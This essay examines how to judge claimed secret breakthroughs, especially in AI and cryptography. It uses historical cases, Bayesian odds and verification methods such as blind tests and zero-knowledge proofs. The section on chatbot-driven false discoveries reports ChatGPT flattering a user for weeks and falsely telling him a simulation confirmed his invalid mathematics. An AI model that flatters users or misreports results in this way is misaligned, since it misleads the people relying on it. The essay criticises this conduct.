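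In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, the public number is 33. To send the message 4, anyone can raise 4 to the 33rd power, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the two primes to work out the exponent that reverses this, which is 7. Dividing 31 to the 7th power by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes, which takes far too long when they have hundreds of digits.

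Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method very like Cocks's soon after. Neither group knew of the British work. GCHQ did not officially disclose that work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The agency began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention.

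A note on an online reprint of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) mentions that Ross Anderson, a security researcher, questioned GCHQ's account. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points to a secret 1986 review that already cited Ellis, Cocks and Williamson. So GCHQ did not make up the story in 1997, though the review alone can't prove what Cocks knew in 1973.

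GCHQ also failed to see much of its discovery's value. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Businesses and private citizens needed these signatures, but they were not allowed to see the work.

IBM kept secret a way of breaking codes called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. IBM's researchers already knew the method when they developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, three years before it became a US national standard. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and according to May's *Cyphernomicon*, Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, acknowledged only then that his team had known about it. Coppersmith's paper *The Data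 Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* describes the safeguards they built into DES, which make the attack require more than 10^15 bytes (about a million gigabytes) of text chosen by the attacker.

In the last days of 2016, DeepMind began secretly testing a new version of AlphaGo in fast online games of Go against the world's top professionals. Playing through an anonymous account, best known as Master, the program won 60 games and lost none. Demis Hassabis revealed its identity about a week later, on 4 January 2017, and in May it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in public. The professionals had tested the program thoroughly without knowing what it was, and without DeepMind having to explain how it worked.

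The fourth case began as a rumour in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that a project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems. Sam Altman later called this an "unfortunate leak". In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that came out of it. According to OpenAI, o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did have something important, as the rumour suggested, but the early system was no threat to humanity.

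Nobody boasted beforehand about the work at GCHQ, IBM or DeepMind. Altman came close to doing so with Q*. The day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, he told an audience that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. He gave no details, and he already ran the company with the best-known AI product in the world.

### Claims that failed or shrank

| Claim | What outsiders had to go on | Time to a clear answer | Outcome |
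|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion, March 1989 | Measurements of heat from a tabletop device | About six weeks | Most physicists rejected it |
| LK-99, July 2023 | A recipe, measurements and a video | Less than four weeks | Not a superconductor |
| 116 proofs about P versus NP, up to 2016 | Written arguments | Days to years | Experts accepted none |
| Verses AI, December 2023 | An open letter | None possible from the letter | Later results on small games |
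| Reflection 70B, September 2024 | Test scores and a model to download | Five days | Scores did not hold up |
| Integral AI, December 2025 | A definition of AGI and the company's account of its trials | None possible from the announcement | No sign of AGI from the company |

Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, both established chemists, claimed at a press conference that they had achieved cold fusion. They said they had passed a current through heavy water and got more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and they concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing. But ordinary fusion of this kind releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger everyone in the laboratory. Fleischmann and Pons reported a tiny fraction of that number. Physicists could therefore see a serious problem before trying to repeat the experiment, and when they did try, most found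 no extra heat.

The South Korean researchers behind LK-99 said it conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They were wrong, but they had published a recipe, so laboratories around the world could make the material and find this out quickly. The researchers' samples turned out to contain copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104°C, which looks somewhat like the onset of superconductivity. Pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

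Gerhard Woeginger, a computer scientist, kept a public list of 116 papers that claimed to settle P versus NP. Some claimed that P equals NP and others that it doesn't, so many had to be wrong whatever the answer was. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent a proof to several experts, who took it seriously and found major gaps within about a week. Most of the other papers never got that much attention. None of the 116 has been accepted, which doesn't mean that somebody found the error in each one, though a correct proof would probably have attracted notice by now.

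Verses AI took out an advertisement in *The New York Times* claiming a breakthrough in active inference, an approach in which an agent acts to make what it observes less surprising. The approach is based on the work of the company's chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Verses asked OpenAI to honour this promise, but its advertisement contained nothing that anyone could test. A year later the company reported that its software had solved all 100 games of Mastermind, the code-guessing game, while OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 71. Mastermind is a poor test of general intelligence, because Donald Knuth showed in 1977 that a simple procedure always solves the standard game within five guesses.

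Reflection 70B was a modified version of an open model from Meta. Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, announced it as the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce his scores, and he apologised. A colleague later traced some of the inflated results to a bug in the testing code. Evidently, a developer's own faulty measurements can lead them to sincerely claim a breakthrough they haven't made.

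Integral AI, a company in Tokyo, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". It defined AGI as learning new skills without human help, safely, and with no more energy than a person would use. A robot could meet that definition in a few tasks and still be far from the full range of human abilities. The announcement came with no model for outsiders to test. A year later, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

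### SubQ

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, came out of secrecy in May 2026 with a language model called SubQ. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, reported that SubQ could take in 12 million tokens at about a fifth of the cost of leading models. SubQ compares each token with only a small number of relevant ones. The company said that doubling the text therefore doubles the computation for attention, rather than quadrupling it as in an ordinary transformer. One engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", after the company whose blood tests did not work.

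Subquadratic hired Appen, a firm that evaluates AI models, to check its claims. Appen published its first results within a week of the launch. In *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) increased the length of the text eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to about a million. A standard implementation of attention took 67 times as long on the longer text, while SubQ's version took 8 times as long. At a million tokens, SubQ's version was 56 times faster than the standard one.

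That figure is for attention alone, which is only part of a model's work. If attention took 90% of a model's running time, speeding it up 56-fold would make the whole model about 9 times faster. The production model was also less accurate than the research model. On a test of finding several scattered pieces of information, it scored 65.9 and the research model scored 83, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ*, which listed a score of 74 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

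The evidence that SubQ can handle 12 million tokens is thin. Appen had tested it at that length shortly before Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported in June that nobody had. In Appen's test, described in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), a smaller "nano" version had to find one planted fact in a text of that length. It succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, but 50 attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate of 90%. Finding a single planted fact is also much easier than reasoning about the whole text.

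Subquadratic built SubQ by replacing the attention in an existing open model and training it further, according to Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*. They do not explain how the replacement selects tokens, so outsiders can time SubQ but can't examine the idea behind it. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* that the company may have something real and useful, but that the public evidence does not show it has solved the problem of quadratic attention.

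Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) announced plans to offer models with context windows of 2 to 12 million tokens later in the year. On 2 December the company released SubQ Savant, which has a window of 4 million tokens (Subquadratic, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). By the company's own figures, Savant scores 92.6% at that length on a set of 13 tasks that require much more than finding one fact. It beats Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at reasoning across documents, 84.5% to 82.2%, but loses to it at programming, 66.4% to 71.0%.

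Subquadratic had a real advance in efficiency, but the context window it has released so far is a third as long as the one it announced. Its chief executive, Justin Dangel, expects that nobody will be building on transformers in a few years. The evidence doesn't support a prediction that strong. Timing tests by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic has also reduced the part of its models' computation that grows quadratically with input length.

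### Jev

TypeSafe worked in secret for two years before releasing its model Jev in September 2026. A program sends Jev some information and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that Jev matches existing LLMs on quick decisions of this kind while being about a hundred times as fast and efficient, and that it "can't hallucinate".

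Customers could check the speed and price immediately. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) used Jev to sort 9,081 doubtful product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. But he points out that TypeSafe's launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 rather than how often it was right. TypeSafe had also not published the data needed to judge Jev's probabilities. If the probabilities are sound, about 80% of the answers that Jev rates at 80% should be correct.

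The claim about hallucination is true only in a narrow sense. Jev can't give an answer that isn't on the list, but it can choose the wrong one. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) showed Jev its own poker hand and its opponent's, which was better. All five times, Jev rated its own hand as ahead and bet everything.

TypeSafe did not publish its research, but outsiders began to infer how Jev worked as soon as they could use it. Hume (2026) sent it 10,000 queries and published a likely design in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* three days after the launch. He thinks Jev keeps the knowledge of an ordinary pretrained LLM and reads probabilities directly from the network's internal numbers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes how developers had begun to build imitations on open models within a week. *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*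 (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had released similar models by mid-October. It also reports that a researcher accuses TypeSafe of copying their work. According to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026), Microsoft's model does the same jobs as Jev, such as sorting requests and checking results.

Two years of secrecy therefore gave TypeSafe a lead of about a month. Its product works and people find it useful, but competitors could hardly have responded so fast if Jev had depended on a principle that nobody else understood.

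### How a track record can change

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted his post.

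OpenAI's next mathematical claims held up much better. Seven months later, one of its models disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. That is 0.4% of the total, though it counts only the mistakes found in the first day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

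A base rate, meaning how often claims of the same kind have proved true, can thus go out of date within a year. By 2026 OpenAI had much better models, and it published proofs, where Weil had offered a post on social media. This justifies more trust in claims that come with a manuscript from a company whose earlier manuscripts have held up, but not in a stranger's theory of intelligence, or even in an OpenAI executive's hints about unreleased work.

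The October 2025 mistake also shows a limit of automatic checking. The solutions GPT-5 found were correct, so a proof checker would have passed them, but it took someone who knew the literature to see that they were not new.

### False discoveries made with chatbots

While the leading companies' claims have become more reliable, false discoveries by individuals have multiplied. One reason is that chatbots learn to flatter users if the people who train them reward agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Long conversations make the problem worse, because a model continues from everything written so far, including its own praise. Within minutes, a chatbot can also produce equations, code and fluent technical prose, which used to be signs that an author had at least studied the subject.

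Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it, *The New York Times* reported. The chatbot persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet, and told him that a simulation had confirmed this. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He wrote to security agencies and experts, but almost nobody replied. Finally, he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation, and it rated the chance that he was right as close to zero.

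*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) is a guide for people in this position. Its warning signs include a long conversation in which an LLM confirms the breakthrough, no previous research in the field, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". Physics, mathematics, AI and consciousness are among the most common subjects of these supposed breakthroughs, and people who believe they have found the key to superintelligence usually draw on at least one of them.

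The guide recommends three checks, in this order:

1. Give a written summary to a leading LLM that has no memory of the project, without saying whose work it is. Ask whether it is valid and new, and decide beforehand how much weight the answer will carry.
2. State a specific prediction that could turn out false, publicly record it along with the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest possible account, with links to the data, and politely ask experts for comments.

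Hiding the author's identity matters because an LLM tends to encourage people who present an idea as their own. The guide also warns against showing criticism to the chatbot that helped with the project, since it will probably explain it away.

The first check is easy but limited. A fresh model will often detect that an equation adds seconds to metres, but METR's tests suggest that models are much less reliable at judging whether a research idea is good, so a favourable answer is only weak evidence. The second check is much stronger, and for a learning method it is fairly simple. The inventor can predict how low a small network's loss will be after a fixed amount of training, then train the network and publish the code.

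A commenter on the guide objected that its second check is too strict, because plenty of good science begins without a hypothesis or an experiment. He would rather ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. In reply, eggsyntax said that people who have been fooled would take any exception as permission to skip the test. Both have a point, but there is little reason to excuse someone who claims a better way for machines to learn from measuring the improvement.

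Work done with an LLM can still have value. Like Brooks, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an LLM that gave enthusiastic responses, in his case Claude, but he also had the training to guide it and a program that checked every step of the result.

### What the record leaves out

The share of successes among the cases above is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new claim is true, because these cases are famous ones and not a random sample. Most ordinary failures are missing, since few people keep records of the private e-mails in which strangers announce a theory of everything. Woeginger's list is unusual in including obscure attempts along with well-known ones, but it covers only one problem.

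Real secrets are missing from the record too, for a different reason. People learned of GCHQ's and IBM's work only after outsiders had made the same discoveries. DeepMind chose to reveal itself, and OpenAI wanted to sell a product. A secret that nobody else rediscovers, and that its owner never uses in public, would not appear in any such record. Schneier points out that nobody outside the US National Security Agency knows whether it had public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. Recent secrets are especially likely to be missing. If an organisation made a discovery in 2015 and kept it secret for 27 years, as GCHQ did, the public would not hear of it until 2042.

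Secrets that never came out affect estimates of how common secret advances are much more than they affect how believable a boast is. Suppose organisations hold 20 real secret advances and only one organisation boasts about its advance, while 100 other people boast of advances they don't have. Secret advances are then fairly common, yet only one boast in 101 is true. Another 200 real secrets that nobody ever mentioned would not make the boasts more believable.

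The record is more useful for showing how long checking takes, which depended little on how grand the claim was. Where claimants released something that others could run, make or read closely, the first serious answers came within days or weeks, even for cold fusion. Verses and Integral AI released nothing of the kind with their announcements, and a year later nobody could yet judge the original claims decisively.

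All four real secrets also belonged to organisations with expert staff. This may reflect who keeps discoveries secret rather than who makes them, because an individual with a real result usually has good reason to publish it. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent a leading mathematics journal a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The editors accepted it in about five weeks. Zhang had worked alone and told almost nobody until he presented the claim and its proof together.

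AI companies probably can't hide an advance for as long as GCHQ did if they use it in a product. Hume worked out a likely design for Jev from its answers, and Epoch AI found signs that Anthropic's models use a form of attention that needs less compute just by timing them. Staff also move between companies and take ideas with them. But outsiders have nothing to measure if a method's developers have never run it at scale or run it only in private.

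## How to weigh a claim that has no published result

When there is nothing to measure in a claimed breakthrough, outsiders can still ask how often similar claims turn out to be true and how this claimant differs from others who made them. Bayes' rule combines the two answers into an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

### Starting odds and evidence

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* gives the rule in this form:

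odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If people making true claims produce a piece of evidence ten times as often as people making false ones, that evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 10. If both groups produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the evidence looks.

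Nobody has counted these claims, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 200 people a year wrongly claim to know how to achieve superintelligence, and that someone makes a correct claim once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The odds that a claim with no supporting evidence is correct are then 0.05 to 200, or 1 to 4,000.

Suppose also that anyone with a real method would pass a certain test, and that false claimants pass it once in 1,000 attempts through luck, error or cheating. Passing multiplies the odds that a claimant has a real method by 1,000, from 1:4,000 to 1:4, or a 20% chance. Over 20 years, 4,000 false claimants and one true one take the test, and about four of the false ones pass along with the true one, so about one in five of those who pass has a real method.

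A pass is therefore a good reason to run a second test. If the second test were equally strict and its errors were independent of the first's, passing both would bring the odds to 250 to 1. But someone who passed the first test by secretly using a commercial LLM would probably pass the second the same way.

| False claims a year | True claims a year | Odds on a bare claim | Chance after passing one test |
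|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 1 to 4,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1 to 40,000 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 to 400 | 71% |

If chatbots persuade ten times as many people that they have made a discovery, the same test result means much less, as the second row shows.

A claimant's confidence is weak evidence. If 90% of people with correct claims sound certain and 85% of people with false claims do, sounding certain multiplies the odds by 1.06, which raises them from 1:4,000 to about 1:3,800. Technical detail used to be better evidence. If 80% of people with correct claims could fill 100 pages with fluent equations and only 10% of people with false claims could, such a manuscript would have multiplied the odds by 8. Chatbots may have brought that multiplier close to 1. Detail is still useful when it gives outsiders something to test.

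### Hume on testimony

The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in a 1748 essay on miracles. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. On one Bayesian reading, this means the event's prior probability must be higher than the probability of getting such testimony if the event never happened. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of happening, and a careful witness would wrongly report it one time in 10,000. After the report, the odds that it happened are still only about 1 to 100.

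Charles Babbage replied to Hume in 1837 that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability. If each report is ten times as likely when the event is real, six reports bring odds of one in a million to about even, and a seventh makes them 10 to 1. Earman likewise finds in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* that Bayes' rule clarifies Hume's reasoning but doesn't support the conclusion that no testimony could ever be enough.

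Babbage's argument assumes that witnesses are independent, but real witnesses rarely are. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that separate reports of a miracle plausibly always influence each other or share a source of error, though he conceded that many reports together might still overcome Hume's objection. Likewise, ten posts that repeat one anonymous source's rumour about an AI laboratory provide about as much evidence as one post.

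Philosophers also disagree about which error rate to use. Peter Millican reads Hume as meaning the typical rate for a whole type of testimony. John Venn pointed out in 1888 that even one person's word is more reliable on some subjects than on others, so an average can mislead. The odds of 1 to 4,000 can mislead in the same way, because they suit a stranger about whom nothing else is known but would be far too low for the head of research at a leading laboratory.

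Keith Parsons notes in an essay published by Internet Infidels that Hume's argument covers only claims that rest on testimony alone. If an unknown person publicly solves a problem that no one else has been able to solve, others no longer have to take that person's word for it.

### Why someone with proof usually shows it

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out what buyers should infer when a seller could prove a product's quality and doesn't. If ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, buyers who can't tell the products apart will pay for the average, 5.5. The seller with quality 10 gains by proving it. The average of the rest is then 5, so the seller with quality 9 gains by proving it too, and so on down the list. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this "unraveling". Only the worst seller has no reason to speak, so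 buyers are right to treat silence as a bad sign.

By the same reasoning, if a breakthrough would be easy to prove, someone who claims it without proving it probably doesn't have it. Suppose that 70% of people with a real method would prove it, 30% would have a good reason not to, and almost no false claimants could offer a convincing proof. The absence of proof then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.3, so a bare claim with odds of 1 to 4,000 drops to about 1 to 13,000.

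According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the result assumes that buyers know the seller has the information and that disclosing it costs nothing. The first assumption fails for a laboratory that says nothing, because it may have nothing to disclose, but it holds for people who boast, since they have already said that they have the information.

The second assumption is often wrong. Proof can reveal the method, as TypeSafe found with Jev. An employee may have signed a contract that forbids any demonstration. Some companies may also be unsure how their audience will react, as *Silence is Safest* examines. A convincing demonstration of a much more powerful AI might delight a company's investors but alarm its regulators.

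Even a perfect excuse for not offering proof can't make a claim more likely than it was at the start. If every true claimant were unable to offer proof, the absence of proof would have a ratio of 1, and the odds would return to 1 to 4,000.

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a company that shows investors an audited financial statement and an impressive demonstration of its new technology. The auditors followed rules that the company didn't write, but the company may have chosen to demonstrate the one task that its product does well.

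### The plea of danger

A claimant may say that proof would be too dangerous to share. This is sometimes true, and a recent case from cryptography shows what can make such a claim believable.

In October 2026 anonymous posts began to suggest that AI laboratories had broken RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) describes what followed. On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the laboratories were holding back something big in cryptography, though he had not seen the work. Two days later he added that the one breakthrough he had specific information about would not endanger any system in use. America 2.0 rated the claim about RSA "low". On 30 November Recht's *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (2026) dismissed the talk as irresponsible.

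Two days after that, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

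Aaronson was right that the laboratories had something, and his word deserved far more weight than the anonymous posts. Recht may still be right about RSA, because neither company has said which systems are weak.

The companies' plea is credible for several reasons. They showed the findings to officials qualified to check them, and the officials publicly confirmed that the disclosures took place. The companies are also acting on the findings at some expense, by moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They also played down the danger, whereas someone seeking attention would probably have exaggerated it. The agencies' support is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the government already planned to phase out RSA between 2030 and 2035 to guard against quantum computers.

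Anthropic consulted outside experts about another set of results. On 16 November it showed several cryptographers an attack on mathematical problems related to some of the newer encryption standards. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave the public a sober account of what the result meant. The reviewers concluded that against the current standards the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than known attacks.

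People who claim a route to superintelligence can make the same plea, and it deserves a fair hearing. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence could run on cheap hardware, publishing the method would be extremely dangerous. But a claimant could safely solve ten problems chosen by outsiders, or let two trusted experts watch. A claimant who refuses that too needs another reason. It is also odd for someone so worried about misuse to announce the discovery, since the announcement would encourage others to look for it.

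### Proving a result and keeping the method

Mathematicians were doing this five centuries ago. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's were cubic equations of a type that he had learned to solve from his teacher's secret rule, such as

x³ + 6x = 20

Tartaglia found a rule of his own shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 within a few hours. Anyone could check an answer by putting it back into the equation. Here x = 2 works, because 8 + 12 = 20. Tartaglia won without explaining his rule, and it stayed secret until Girolamo Cardano published it in 1545.

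The RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, are a modern equivalent. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number and claimed that it divided one of them, RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that a single division was enough to confirm it, although Lu's only explanation was a dubious remark about "good old paper and pencil". Later reports credited AI agents. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the larger RSA-896 was factored 16 days after RSA-260.

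*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both of its factors. One factor ends in 919 and the other in 489. Multiplying those endings gives 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can check all the digits in an instant.

A correct factor proves that somebody found it, but doesn't show what method they used. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to a known algorithm running on graphics chips, with no new mathematics.

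Outsiders also need to choose the problem. One research paper announced that a quantum computer had factored a 2048-bit RSA number, the size that real systems use. *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* explains that the researchers had picked numbers whose two prime factors were almost identical, in one case differing by just 6. If the primes are q and q + 6, then

q × (q + 6) + 9 = (q + 3)²

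so anyone can add 9 and take the square root. Take 187. Adding 9 gives 196, which is 14², and the factors are 14 − 3 = 11 and 14 + 3 = 17. A pocket calculator could do the same for much longer numbers if it had room for the digits.

Machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures work similarly, because readers can verify the theorem without knowing how anyone found the proof. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) mentions two safeguards for the proof of that hypothesis. Several different checking programs accepted the proof, and they checked it against a formal statement that other people had already vetted. Without an agreed statement, a claimant could prove something easier that looked the same.

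But a test like this weakens as public AI improves. In 2024, a stranger who produced machine-checked proofs of several famous conjectures would have had something extraordinary. At the end of 2026, a stranger with the same proofs might have produced them with a good public LLM. A claimant now has to do something the best available models can't, or match them with far less data or computing power.

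#### Hiding the answer too

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a solution exists without showing it to them. Bernstein and Gregory (2026), in *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs*, explain one for colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. It goes like this:

1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, puts the colour of each point in a locked box, and hands over the boxes.
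2. The verifier picks one connection, and the prover unlocks the boxes at its two ends.
3. If the two colours differ, they start again with a new random swap.

The verifier learns only that two colours differ, because the prover randomly swaps the colours around every round. A prover without a valid colouring must have at least one bad connection. In a network with 10 connections, the verifier has at least a 1 in 10 chance of finding one each round. The standard procedure runs 10² = 100 rounds, so the chance that a cheat passes them all is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

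Mathematicians can translate any problem with quickly checkable answers into a colouring problem, so someone could use this technique to show that they had a proof of a theorem. Nobody can yet translate the claim "this method leads to superintelligence" in the same way. Google used the technique to keep the details of a quantum computing advance from people who might misuse them, but Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired.

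#### Proving who was first

In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers an anagram of a Latin sentence announcing that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. Robert Hooke published the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv" in 1676 and revealed two years later that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. Both men could prove that they had made their claims first, but only Hooke's was correct. Galileo had mistaken Saturn's rings for two more bodies.

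A claimant can now use a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Someone who publishes the code today and the file next year therefore proves that the file existed today, but not that its contents are true. A person could also easily cheat by publishing 1,024 codes, one for every possible result of ten coin tosses, and later revealing only the file that turned out to be right. Observers should ask how many codes the person has published.

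#### Blind tests

The most informative check on a new learning method is a test that outsiders design and run. They could collect data that the claimant has never seen, such as text written that week, and keep half of it sealed. The claimant's program would train on the other half, on the outsiders' machine, with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. The outsiders would then measure the program's loss on the sealed half and compare it with the loss of an ordinary transformer trained under the same conditions. The claimant would not have to show anyone the code and could delete the program afterwards.

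A test can easily rule out luck. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in 1,024 attempts, and with 20 questions about once in a million. Adding more questions after that helps little, because cheating or a badly designed test is then a likelier explanation for a pass than luck. A fair test also has to allow for scale. The transformer's advantage was small in small training runs, so claimants should say in advance how large a run their method needs.

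### What silence means now

Competitors could build on the transformer because Google had published it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had become much more guarded about publishing its research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reprints what one told the newspaper: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

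OpenAI had started withholding details earlier. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. The loss figures it released in November 2026 were an exception.

Silence is weaker evidence that nothing has happened when a laboratory is less likely to publish its advances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a given laboratory made a major advance last year. If it would have published such an advance 80% of the time, a year of silence lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would have published only 20% of the time, silence lowers it to about 8%. Silence doesn't raise the chance above 10% in either case. People who say that a laboratory has gone "suspiciously quiet" have to show that it would have said more if it had found nothing.

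A real advance should also leave indirect signs, some of them easier to read than others:

- **Chip orders.** A laboratory whose new method improves with scale has a reason to buy more chips. But laboratories that are only scaling up LLMs buy them too, and a method as efficient as the one Byrnes imagines might need hardly any.
- **Hiring.** Sudden recruitment from an unusual field, such as neuroscience, would be a clue. General movements of staff are harder to interpret. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). They may have expected a breakthrough there, but Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's publication rules had made it less attractive.
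- **Prices.** A large price cut may mean that a company has found a cheaper method. It may also mean that the company is selling at a loss to win customers, so the cut is better evidence if it lasts.
- **Unexplained performance.** This is the strongest sign, because a company can't easily fake it once outsiders choose the tasks. AlphaGo's anonymous wins over professionals were a sign of this kind.

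These signs often have a common cause. If chip orders, hiring and price cuts each tripled the odds independently, together they would multiply the odds by 27. If all three followed from one big investment, they would raise the odds little more than threefold.

### A theorist, a start-up and a chief scientist

The same claim deserves different weight depending on who makes it. The comparison below shows how far each claim should move the illustrative 50% chance of ASI by 2035. The figures are again only examples.

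**An unknown theorist** loses little by being wrong and may gain attention, though most such people probably believe what they say. With no track record, the odds start at 1 to 4,000. Arithmetic alone is enough to reject some claims. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Has RSA-2048 been cracked With a Quantum Computer?* reports Ed Gerck's claim to have broken encryption with more than 10^1000 decimal digits, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. That is far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write such a number down. The standard RSA-2048 challenge number has 617 digits, and its two factors would fit in a short paragraph.

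A small blind training run is the test to request from a theorist. Matching the largest GPT-2 now costs less than $100, so a lack of money is a poor excuse for not doing one unless the method works only at large scale.

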